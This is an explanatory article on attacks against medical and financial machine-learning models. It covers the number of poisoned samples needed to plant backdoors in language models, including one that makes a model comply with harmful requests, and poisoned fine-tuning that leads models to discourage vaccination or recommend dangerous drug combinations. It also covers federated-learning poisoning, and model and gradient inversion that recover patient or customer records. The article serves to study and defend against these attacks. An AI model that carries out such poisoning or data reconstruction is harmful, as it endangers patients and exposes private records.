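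On the FDA's scale, a missed cancer could be catastrophic, while most false alarms would be minor or serious. But a doctor who wants to bill for extra procedures needs false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, without using a manipulated model. An insurer trying to avoid paying for treatment, or anyone trying to hurt a patient, would want missed diagnoses instead.

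## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a medical model?

An attacker can also mislead a clinical model by poisoning its training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) argues that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, and that 100 to 500 can be enough whatever the size of the dataset, even though medical datasets can contain millions of records.

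For large datasets, it matters a great deal whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of images. An attacker who had to poison 2.5% of a million training images would need 25,000 poisoned images. If 250 are enough, that is only 0.025% of the data, and a radiology technician could add them over a few weeks of ordinary work.

Experiments support the claim fairly well for backdoors, which depend on a rare trigger. The evidence is much weaker for poisoning that teaches a model wrong answers to ordinary medical questions.

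### What the claim rests on

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and applied the results to healthcare, but ran no experiments of their own. They list success rates of 60% to 95% for attacks on language models, image classifiers and scheduling programs. Most of the experiments behind these figures used standard text and photo datasets or simulated environments, and only some used medical images.

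Some entries in the summary don't match the studies they cite. One, under clinical documentation and diagnosis, credits a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues with results for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study made a model called T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative, using as few as 100 poisoned examples.

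Abtahi and colleagues explain the small numbers by repetition. Training often makes three to five passes over the data, so the model sees 250 poisoned samples

250 × 3 = 750 to 250 × 5 = 1,250 times.

One argument is that the model sees each poisoned sample three to five times during training, and that this is enough to plant a behaviour however much clean data there is. But the model sees each clean sample just as often. If 250 of a million images are poisoned and training makes five passes, the model sees poisoned images 1,250 times and clean ones about five million times, so the poisoned share is still 0.025%. Repetition therefore can't explain why the share doesn't matter.

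A more likely explanation is that adding clean records does little to make the model unlearn a backdoor if the trigger never appears in them. This is also an inference, but it fits the experiments below.

The paper's eight attack scenarios are hypothetical too. In one, 250 to 300 poisoned images cause a pneumonia detector to miss the disease in one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for the other three, which include attacks on organ allocation and intensive care rationing.

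### 250 documents and a trigger

The best evidence for the claim comes from Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

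Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data (about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked on both, even though the shares differed by a factor of more than 20. It also worked when the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes.

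These models trained on each poisoned document about once. In Anthropic's published charts, the two largest models began producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 750 exposures in the repetition argument.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

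They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. A hospital is much more likely to fine-tune a language model than to train one from scratch. In this test, the backdoor made a model called Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

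where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 out of 100,000. A hundred times more data would therefore cost the attacker only four more examples.

Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, so theirs summarizes their tests and is not a general law. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, raised that number from 20 to 90.

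### From gibberish to harmful advice

A doctor who receives gibberish knows something is wrong, so the main harm is losing the tool. A more dangerous backdoor would give plausible but wrong advice, such as too low a dose for a certain kind of patient. Souly and colleagues didn't test medical behaviour. Their fine-tuning test shows the pattern holds for at least one kind of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models bypass safety guardrails or write insecure code than to make them produce gibberish.

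It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. Abtahi and colleagues note that healthcare increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion parameters, at least seven times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

A backdoor also has to survive any later training. In the German test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training of this kind nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour that the poisoning had caused, and a hospital that doesn't know which advice is wrong would find it much harder to write the right corrections.

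Other evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived, particularly in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the original training. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic safety training.

Anthropic argues that getting any text into a company's training data is harder for attackers than writing enough of it. This is reassuring for models trained on web pages but less so for a hospital's own model, because hospital staff add records to the model's training data as part of their jobs.

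### False medical claims in training text

An attacker can also plant false claims that need no trigger phrase, so anyone who asks about the subject might receive bad advice.

Alber and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, says they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the false information was AI-generated.

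The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. The increase is modest, and the prompts were adversarial, so the effect on ordinary patients' questions could differ. But the attack was cheap and technically simple, and even a modest increase could mean many harmful answers from a widely used model.

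The attack was larger than the percentage suggests, because 0.001% of a 100-billion-token training set is a million tokens, more than twice the amount of poisoned text in the 250 documents. The figure also doesn't show whether the same million tokens would work in a dataset ten times larger. Unlike a trigger phrase, a false claim about vaccines is contradicted by many accurate pages, so extra clean data may protect better against this attack than against a backdoor.

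The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. These tests sample a broad range of knowledge, and a model can score well while repeating a few false claims that no question covers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers can't rely on benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety and should test for misinformation directly.

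As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of the items it flagged were harmful. If harmful answers are rarer in practice than in the test, a larger share of the flagged items will be harmless.

The filter also depends on the quality of its database. Many knowledge graphs draw on published medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt these graphs with AI-written text. A hospital would be safer with a database that experts have checked than with one that adds new papers automatically.

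*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for medical chatbots that look up documents or act on a user's behalf, prompt injection through a web page or clinical note is often a more pressing danger than poisoning. Prompt injection takes effect immediately and doesn't have to survive training.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested behaviour much more harmful than gibberish. The researchers used malicious prompts to generate bad advice about real hospital notes, then fine-tuned language models on that advice. They wanted the models to discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned examples.

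| Model | Vaccine, clean | Vaccine, poisoned | Dangerous drugs, clean | Dangerous drugs, poisoned | MRI scan, clean | MRI scan, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 60% | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 22% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 13% | 5% | 95% | 47% | 98% |

Malicious instructions in the prompt had a similar effect on most models. They made GPT-4o recommend dangerous drug combinations 61% of the time, about as often as poisoning did. The exception was PMC-LLaMA 13B, a medical model that was bad at following instructions of any kind. Malicious prompts raised its rate of dangerous recommendations only from 2.5% to 11%, but poisoned fine-tuning raised it to 74%.

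These results show how much harm a poisoned medical model could do, but they don't show that a few hundred samples would be enough. The researchers write that the attack requires a "substantial" number of poisoned samples. Harmful advice became more common as the poisoned percentage rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. An insider who adds a few records to a large dataset would poison a far smaller share of it.

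The contrast with the backdoor experiments makes sense because, without a trigger, clean examples show the model the right answer to the same kind of question and so counteract the poison. However, the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together in this study, so it can't separate their effects.

The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on poisoned examples and found little change on three medical benchmarks. Most scores were close to those of models fine-tuned on clean examples. But the model that recommended dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on one benchmark, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart, and the model that discouraged vaccination scored 3.7 percentage points lower on another. Both gaps are probably too large to be chance, but a hospital would struggle to notice them without a clean version of its model for comparison.

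In Llama 3.3 70B, the parameters added by fine-tuning also tended to be larger when more of the examples were poisoned. Shrinking the largest ones cut the attack's success rate on X-rays from 100% to 72% but reduced it less on some other tasks. A hospital could check for this sign of poisoning only if it had access to the model's parameters, which companies usually keep private.

### One bad hospital in four

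Hospitals that use federated learning can't check one another's data. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested what happens when one hospital's data are bad. Their model converts a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to the radiation of a real CT scan.

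The errors are in Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT scans, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Planning software uses these values to calculate how much radiation different tissues will absorb, so a scan that looks right can still lead to a wrong dose.

Four centres, A to D, trained the model, and a fifth, E, only tested it. The server combined the centres' updates by taking either the mean or the median of each parameter. Raggio and colleagues added noise to the training data of one centre at a time. The table shows the average error at the other centres, in Hounsfield units, when centre C was poisoned.

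| Tested at | No attack, average | Pure noise, average | Pure noise, median | 10% noise, average | 10% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | 87 | 504 | 89 | 95 | 85 |
| Centre B | 119 | 842 | 118 | 132 | 110 |
| Centre D | 69 | 683 | 99 | 79 | 75 |
| Centre E | 107 | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |

When changes from different centres were averaged, one centre's noise made the model useless everywhere. Using the median instead largely prevented this, because one extreme value can't move it far. If three centres propose changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to a parameter and a fourth proposes 50, the average is 12.65 but the median is 0.25.

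Some damage remained even with the median. When Raggio and colleagues replaced centre D's data with noise, the error at centre C was 127, about 30 units higher than without an attack. They think this could matter clinically, but they measured errors in the images, not in radiation doses. Their test sets were also small, with only about three patients at each of the smaller centres.

The attacker's share of the data seems to matter in this kind of attack. Centres C and D had 21 and 29 of the 79 patients at the four training centres, and pure noise from either raised the error elsewhere to between 504 and 842 under averaging. Centres A and B had 15 and 14 patients, and noise from either raised it only to between 183 and 249. Random noise affects the whole model and has to outweigh the good data, while a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. One hospital sending noise among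 fifty would probably do much less damage.

Pure noise is also easy to notice, because it visibly degrades the model's scans. Noise at the 10% level is a more realistic threat. The median had no consistent advantage against it, and Raggio and colleagues suggest that it may look like ordinary differences between the centres' scanners. Routine quality checks mostly test whether the anatomy looks plausible, so they could miss small errors in density. The study didn't test backdoors like those of Fime and colleagues, which can leave a model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

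The number of dishonest participants may matter more than how heavily each one poisons its data, according to research cited in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026). The paper also cites a study that found federated learning more robust in practice than earlier work had suggested, even with simple defences that need few resources.

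### Why poisoning can outlast its discovery

Deleting poisoned records does not fix a model that has already been trained on them. The hospital has to retrain the model on clean data or replace it, and even then, other hospitals may still be using copies with the same fault.

Models are often copied because training a large one is expensive. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how researchers share the parameters of trained models, which clinical teams then adapt to extract information from records or summarise notes. If a shared model has a backdoor, every model built from it may have the backdoor too. Fine-tuning on local data might remove it, but a hospital can't count on this because the evidence on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning is mixed.

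Abtahi and colleagues project that poisoning at a single supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, but they did not measure this. They add that contracts may prevent hospitals from inspecting a commercial model, and that suppliers have good reasons not to publicise a problem.

An attacker who can alter a shared model directly doesn't need to poison any data. Checking the training records would not reveal this kind of attack, called model poisoning. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters was enough to plant false medical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The experiments covered 1,025 such facts.

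Hospitals also learn about a model's mistakes slowly. Suppose a model reads scans from 100 patients with early lung cancer each year and normally misses 10 of the cancers. A backdoor then makes it miss every cancer in a group that makes up 5% of these patients. That adds four or five missed cancers a year, but the number already varies by about three from chance alone, so the total would not look alarming. The hospital may also learn of each missed cancer only when the patient becomes ill, months or years later.

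Checking each group of patients separately would make a backdoor much easier to detect. If a group included five cancers, a model that normally misses one in ten would miss all five by chance only about once in 100,000 times. But the hospital has to choose the right group, and a backdoor's trigger may not correspond to any category in its records.

Staff might not recognize even a clear pattern of errors as an attack. Abtahi and colleagues expect them to blame known inequalities in healthcare, which are often the right explanation. They cite a formula for kidney function that included the patient's race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. Nobody had tampered with the formula, and doctors could read every term in it.

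One paper estimates that poisoning would go unnoticed for three to six months in a scheduling program and for three to five years in organ allocation. These figures are expert judgements, because the paper documents no real attack in which the delay could be measured.

Privacy rules can slow the investigation further. A hospital has to compare data from many patients to find coordinated false records, and it may need to see other hospitals' data to trace a poisoned federated model. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both allow some analysis for security or healthcare operations. Abtahi and colleagues say these practical obstacles can be overcome, but that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

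In the meantime, the poisoned records may stay in the archive and corrupt the next model too. Alruwaili and Moulahi propose a tamper-proof log of every update that hospitals send to a joint model. The log would help investigators find which hospital sent a harmful update, though it can't show which patient records were false.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest running models from several suppliers alongside older versions of the current model, and investigating when they start to disagree about a particular group of patients. An attack on one supplier would then stand out unless the others had built on the same poisoned base model. Nobody has tested this system in a clinic, and Abtahi and colleagues don't know how many false alarms it would raise.

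## What can be recovered from a model about patients, bank customers and households?

Model inversion produces guesses, whether the attacker wants one missing fact, such as a patient's genetic marker, or a whole scan or loan application. The attacker often can't tell which guesses are right, so the results are harder to exploit than records copied from a hospital's database.

### Guessing a patient's genes from a drug dose

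The warfarin study that named model inversion is old, but it is unusual in examining patients' health as well as the leak itself. The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, so dosing models include them. Researchers often publish these models but keep the patients' data private.

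Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether a published model gives those genes away. They fitted a linear model to the records of 2,644 patients from an international dataset. Their attacker had the model and knew how common each trait was. The attacker also knew the target's background and the dose on which the target had finally settled. To find the genotype, the attacker lists every combination of traits that fits the known facts, runs each through the model, and chooses

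the genotype v that maximises the sum, over all combinations containing v, of P(combination) × P(actual dose | predicted dose).

This extends the rule from the fraud example to several unknown facts and a model that makes errors. The first factor assumes the traits are independent, and the second is large when the model's prediction is close to the patient's real dose.

Suppose a patient takes 3 milligrams a day, and the model would predict 6, 4.5 or 3 milligrams for the three possible VKORC1 genotypes. The genotypes have frequencies of 36%, 36% and 28%, and the attacker gives them relative weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for how well their predictions fit the real dose. Multiplying each frequency by its weight gives 0.036, 0.18 and 0.28. Dividing by the sum gives the third genotype a probability of about 56%, so the attacker picks it even though it is the rarest.

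In the experiment, the attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model built specifically to predict this genotype from the same data did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model beat always guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75% of the time.

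The harm from this leak is probably small, since a VKORC1 genotype mostly reveals how someone responds to warfarin. The attacker also needs the patient's dose, which a pharmacist, insurer or relative might know but most people would not. The same method would be more worrying if applied to a gene linked to a serious inherited disease.

### What protecting the genes cost the patients

Stated formally, differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

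P(result from D₁ is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D₂ is in S).

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody's record was in the training data. Seeing the model can raise the attacker's odds to at most e^ε to 1. That is a probability of 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5, so the formal guarantee offers little protection at the higher value.

Fredrikson and colleagues built private versions of the warfarin model by adding noise while fitting it. They simulated a clinical trial with 853 patients whose records had not been used to train the model. Each simulated patient started on a fixed 10 milligrams a day, a dose from the ordinary genetic model, or a dose from a private one. The simulation covered 90 days of blood tests and dose changes, with the same adjustment rules for everyone after the first week. It estimated each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

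| Privacy setting | How well the attack predicted VKORC1 | Patients' risk compared with the fixed dose |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25 to 1 | Little better than guessing (5 points better at ε = 1) | Higher for stroke, bleeding and death |
| ε = 5 | Better for patients in the training data than for others | Higher for stroke, bleeding and death |
| ε = 20 to 100 | Within 3 to 5 points of the unprotected model | Apparently lower for stroke and death, unclear for bleeding |

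At the stricter privacy settings, the risk of death or another bad outcome was up to 26% higher than with the fixed dose. The fixed dose uses no genetic information, so it leaks none. No setting both hid the gene and improved on the fixed dose.

The study also tested a second protection method, which releases an artificial dataset for others to build models from. At every setting tested, this method leaked more about VKORC1 than the private linear models did, and the attack's accuracy reached almost 63%. Two systems with the same ε can therefore reveal quite different amounts about an attribute.

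These results come from a simulation and from noise methods that are now more than a decade old. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) used the same warfarin data with a simpler method, adding noise to the finished model's parameters. At a suitable noise level, the dose predictions remained satisfactory, and a new limit on how well an attacker could infer VKORC1 suggested that the leak was smaller than ε had indicated. The trade-off may therefore be milder than it looked in 2014. But the later work measured errors in the predicted dose, not strokes and deaths, and the earlier private models harmed their simulated patients through small dosing errors.

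### Is a correct guess a leak?

Fredrikson and colleagues also ran their attack on patients whose records were not in the model's training data, and it was only about three percentage points less accurate on VKORC1. The attacker would therefore have kept most of the advantage against someone who had refused to take part in the research.

Many privacy researchers conclude that most of this isn't a privacy violation. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar argument in 2016. The best-known example is in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 statement by ten specialists, including Cynthia Dwork, another of the inventors. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a raised risk. The statement argues that to call this a violation is "to define science to be a privacy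 attack". The studies didn't violate Mr S's privacy, since scientists could have done them all before he was born.

The signatories were responding to researchers who had found that protected US census data could be used to predict voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses about as accurately as the older data. The researchers saw this as a failure of differential privacy, but the signatories saw it as a success because the method is supposed to hide individuals and preserve patterns in the population.

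A researcher can separate the two effects by running the same attack on people in the training data and on similar people outside it. Only the difference in accuracy counts as a leak from the data. The researcher can also compare the attack with imputation, in which an attacker without the model fills in the missing fact from general statistics.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made both comparisons. In one test on Texas hospital records, attackers had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. About 28% of the records belonged to Hispanic patients, so about 28 of 100 random picks would be right. The attackers had some complete records of other patients to learn from. The table shows how many of their 100 picks were right.

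| Method | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Black-box attack | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| White-box attack | 64 | 51 | 50 |

An attacker who already had plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model. For an attacker with only 50 records, access to the model's internal workings doubled the number of correct picks. Black-box attacks from earlier papers did badly, and in most tests three of the four versions that Jayaraman and Evans tried were less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

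Comparing people inside and outside the training data supports the sceptics. On models trained with differential privacy, the white-box attack was right for 49% of its top picks inside the hospital training data and 48% outside it. In a similar test on census records, the figures were 88% and 89%. Jayaraman and Evans also found an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom the attack exposed but imputation missed. After they removed these patients' records and retrained the model, 23 of the 39 were still exposed.

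Differential privacy with ε = 1 didn't reduce the attack's success either. It limits the effect of any one record, but the attack relied on patterns spread across thousands of records.

Jayaraman and Evans still reject the idea that such attacks are harmless. It makes no difference to a person whose ethnicity or illness becomes known whether the attacker inferred it from their own record or from other people's. The smoking example also depends on a textbook fact. If the relevant pattern isn't already public, releasing the model publishes it, which is why the attackers with 50 records benefited.

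This reply seems right about harm, but the objection seems right about remedies. Neither withholding a patient's data nor using differential privacy prevents this kind of inference. A hospital can only restrict who uses the model or how much detail its answers contain.

### Rebuilding a record from a finished model

An attacker who wants more than one attribute can search for an input that the model strongly associates with a chosen category c. The attacker looks for

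the x that maximises P(c | x) − λ × R(x),

where P(c | x) is the model's confidence that x belongs to the category, R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unrealistic, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The result is a typical member of the category, which isn't necessarily anybody's actual record.

Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for a category, so how much it reveals about a person depends on how many people share that category. In the face-recognition attack that Fredrikson and colleagues described in 2015, each category was one person, so the typical image showed that person's face. A model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal" has thousands of patients in each category, and a typical image would be a generic X-ray that identifies nobody. Most diagnostic and credit models also group many people into each category.

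Generative models can leak training data more directly. A model that produces artificial scans, or one trained on health records to write clinical text, may reproduce a training example almost exactly when asked for a new one. This is called memorisation, and *Securing AI Systems* lists the attack that exploits it, data extraction, separately from model inversion.

The share of a model's output copied from its training data differs from the share of patients whose data is copied. If a model generates 1,000 scans and 300 are copies of scans from the same three patients, 30% of the output is copied but only three patients are exposed. A lower share of copies could be more serious if each copy came from a different patient. A copied scan usually has no name on it, so an attacker needs another way to identify the patient, whereas a copied clinical note may contain names and dates.

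A hospital holds the original images, so it can search a model's output for copies before sharing it. An attacker, who lacks the originals, may not know which of the output images show real patients.

### How a shared update reveals the data behind it

In federated learning, the attacker can also work from the updates that participants send to the server. The toy fraud model shows why this can succeed. Suppose one bank trains it on a single honest payment, with an amount of a = 1.2 at night (b = 1). The score of 0.4 corresponds to a fraud probability of about 0.6, and since the right answer was 0, the error is 0.6. The standard training rule calculates a gradient, which shows how each parameter affects the loss. The gradient is the error times a for the first parameter, the error times b for the second, and the error alone for the constant:

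0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and 0.6.

Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover 1.2 and 1, the exact details of the payment. They can also work out the label, because the error would have been negative if the payment had been fraudulent.

Mixing several payments makes recovery much harder. If the bank adds an honest daytime payment with a = 0.5, whose error is about 0.12, the totals become 0.78, 0.6 and 0.72. Dividing the first two totals by the third now gives 1.08 and 0.83, which match neither payment.

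Larger networks seldom allow such simple division, so gradient inversion usually works by trial and error. The attacker invents an input and a label, calculates the gradient they would have produced, and keeps adjusting them to find

the x and y that minimise the distance between ∇L(θ, x, y) and g,

where g is the gradient the attacker observed and ∇L(θ, x, y) is the one the invented example would produce.

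The most important assumption in these experiments is how the server behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure and only studies the updates it receives from participants. A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that those updates reveal more.

### Scans and radiology reports

Raggio and colleagues tested gradient inversion on the federated model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the training protocol but tries to reconstruct patient images from the updates it receives. They made the attack easier by calculating each update from one image slice instead of the usual eight, but it still recovered only the rough outline of the anatomy. No reconstruction scored above 0.16 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. This is reassuring, but the attack method dates from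 2019, so the result is weak evidence about how newer attacks would perform.

Membership inference worked far better on the same model. The attacker took a patient's MRI and CT scans and compared the change they would cause in the model with the update each hospital had sent. The AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training case above a random case from outside the training data, was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 would be guesswork. Because the attacker already had the scans, the attack could mainly reveal which hospital had contributed them.

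Secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server sees only their sum, cut the attack's AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56 without affecting the synthetic scans. Raggio and colleagues call these values near random, but 0.23 is some way below 0.5, the score for random guessing, and an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.77. Small test sets may explain the low value, but this needs checking.

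Secure aggregation can also interfere with defences against poisoning. The median rule that protected this model from one hospital's bad data has to compare the hospitals' individual updates, but standard secure aggregation hides them, so hospitals can't simply turn on both defences.

Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that an honest-but-curious server would struggle to reconstruct images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of modern image classifiers and three object detectors, and concluded that reconstruction was improbable in up-to-date systems, even from an update based on a single image. One small detector was vulnerable, but only when participants trained it in an unusual mode. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software and so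 benefits from this conclusion, although they strengthened the existing attacks before reporting that the attacks failed. The conclusion does not cover malicious servers or attackers who have a generative model of similar images.

A November study, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), shows how much those exclusions matter. It examined a form of fine-tuning in which participants train and share only a small set of added parameters. This should help privacy because the updates contain less information, and existing attacks on such updates often returned images with their pieces jumbled. To reconstruct the images, the server specified a model with extra parameters that record where each piece belongs, and used an image generator trained on similar pictures. On small photographs, the average squared error was about a tenth of that of an older attack using the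 same kind of generator, with comparable improvements on pictures of faces and cars.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it discloses the extra parameters, which also make the model slightly better at its task. Valadi and colleagues would probably disagree, since their server isn't allowed to modify the model. Whoever designs a model shared by hospitals can make it leak data without doing anything that looks suspicious. The study by Badiya and colleagues didn't use medical images, though, and an attacker would need a generator trained on similar scans. That is easier for chest X-rays, which exist in large public collections, than for rare conditions.

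Retinal images are more identifying than some other medical images because the pattern of blood vessels is distinctive enough that even an unnamed image could be traced to a person. According to *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, attackers may be able to recover information about these images from shared model updates under certain conditions.

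For text, *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* examined a worst case in which a malicious server could change the model's structure. The study argues that this assumption suits international projects, where oversight may be inconsistent and insiders can't be ruled out. The reports were divided into 32-token pieces, so an attacker who recovered every piece would still have to work out which ones belonged together.

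Concern about gradient inversion has affected one hospital project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared parameters might contain sensitive information and that one participant could reconstruct the other's data, though not easily. The project was not extended. The regulator has since become more favourable towards federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks. The pilot's model used tables of patient data, so the findings on images may not apply to it.

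### Loan applications and income records

Reconstructed tables are harder for an attacker to check than reconstructed images. Anyone can see whether a picture looks like a scan, but a row with an age of 43 and an income of €31,000 looks equally plausible whether it is right or wrong.

*TabLeak* (2022) reconstructed participants' data from the updates they shared during training. It repeated the reconstruction many times and relied on the columns where the attempts agreed. Its tests included German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. The attack recovered useful information in every setting tested, even when participants trained for many steps before sharing an update. An older attack designed for images was often no better than random guessing in those conditions. But the reconstructions were incomplete, and agreement between attempts doesn't prove that a value is correct.

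A malicious server can get exact records and know that they are exact. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server sets the first layer of a neural network so that each neuron responds only to records above its threshold. The server subtracts one neuron's response from the next to isolate the records between their two thresholds. If there is only one, the division from the fraud example returns it exactly. An algebraic test shows whether the server has isolated a single record. If not, the server sets the thresholds closer together in the next round.

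On US census data about people's incomes, the attack recovered all 2,048 of one participant's records within 11 rounds, with no false ones. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, under conditions that favoured it. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. The new attack can also recover the value the model was learning to predict, in this case the person's income.

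If a group of banks shared a model of this kind, whoever ran the server could in principle read their customers' records. This would be nearly as severe as an ordinary data breach, although the rows would probably lack names and the attacker would have to match them to people by age, job and address. The attack would work only if the banks accepted the server's parameters without checking them and the model was a fairly simple neural network, whereas many lenders use decision trees. Diana and colleagues leave open how well the attack works against secure aggregation or added noise.

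Evidence on inferring a single attribute of a bank's customers is weaker. The closest is from Jayaraman and Evans, who used census records containing the sort of personal details a lender might hold. They tested how well attackers could identify Asian people in the data. When the attackers had 500 records from an unrepresentative sample, about 46% of imputation's top 100 picks were correct, compared with about 85% for the white-box attack. When they had 5,000 representative records, imputation reached 91% and the white-box attack did not improve on it.

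This matters because lenders are often barred from using race in credit decisions, and many don't record it. However, the census model used race as an input. A lawful credit model normally wouldn't, so it might reveal less. The white-box attack also requires the model's parameters, and an ordinary applicant sees only the decision. The more likely attacker is an employee, or a company that has bought or licensed the model.

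### What a household's electricity use reveals

Electricity readings can reveal a household's habits without any attack on a model. If a smart meter records use every half hour, an empty home with a fridge and a few devices on standby might use 0.1 kilowatt-hours between readings. A 9-kilowatt electric shower running for eight minutes adds 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which is easy to see, while a 3-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes adds only 0.15, which could come from many other appliances. Half-hourly readings therefore show roughly when people get up, go out, come home and go on holiday. Readings taken every second or so reveal much more, because many appliances have a recognisable pattern when they switch on and off. These readings might show that somebody works nights or runs a medical device while asleep.

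Anyone who has the raw readings can make these inferences. Using machine learning to make them isn't model inversion, because the information comes from the meter. A leak from a forecasting model matters only if it gives the readings, or something like them, to someone who didn't already have them. An energy supplier that bills by the half hour already has the readings and would learn little by attacking its own forecasts, but an outside company running a federated scheme, in which the readings are supposed to stay in people's homes, could learn a lot.

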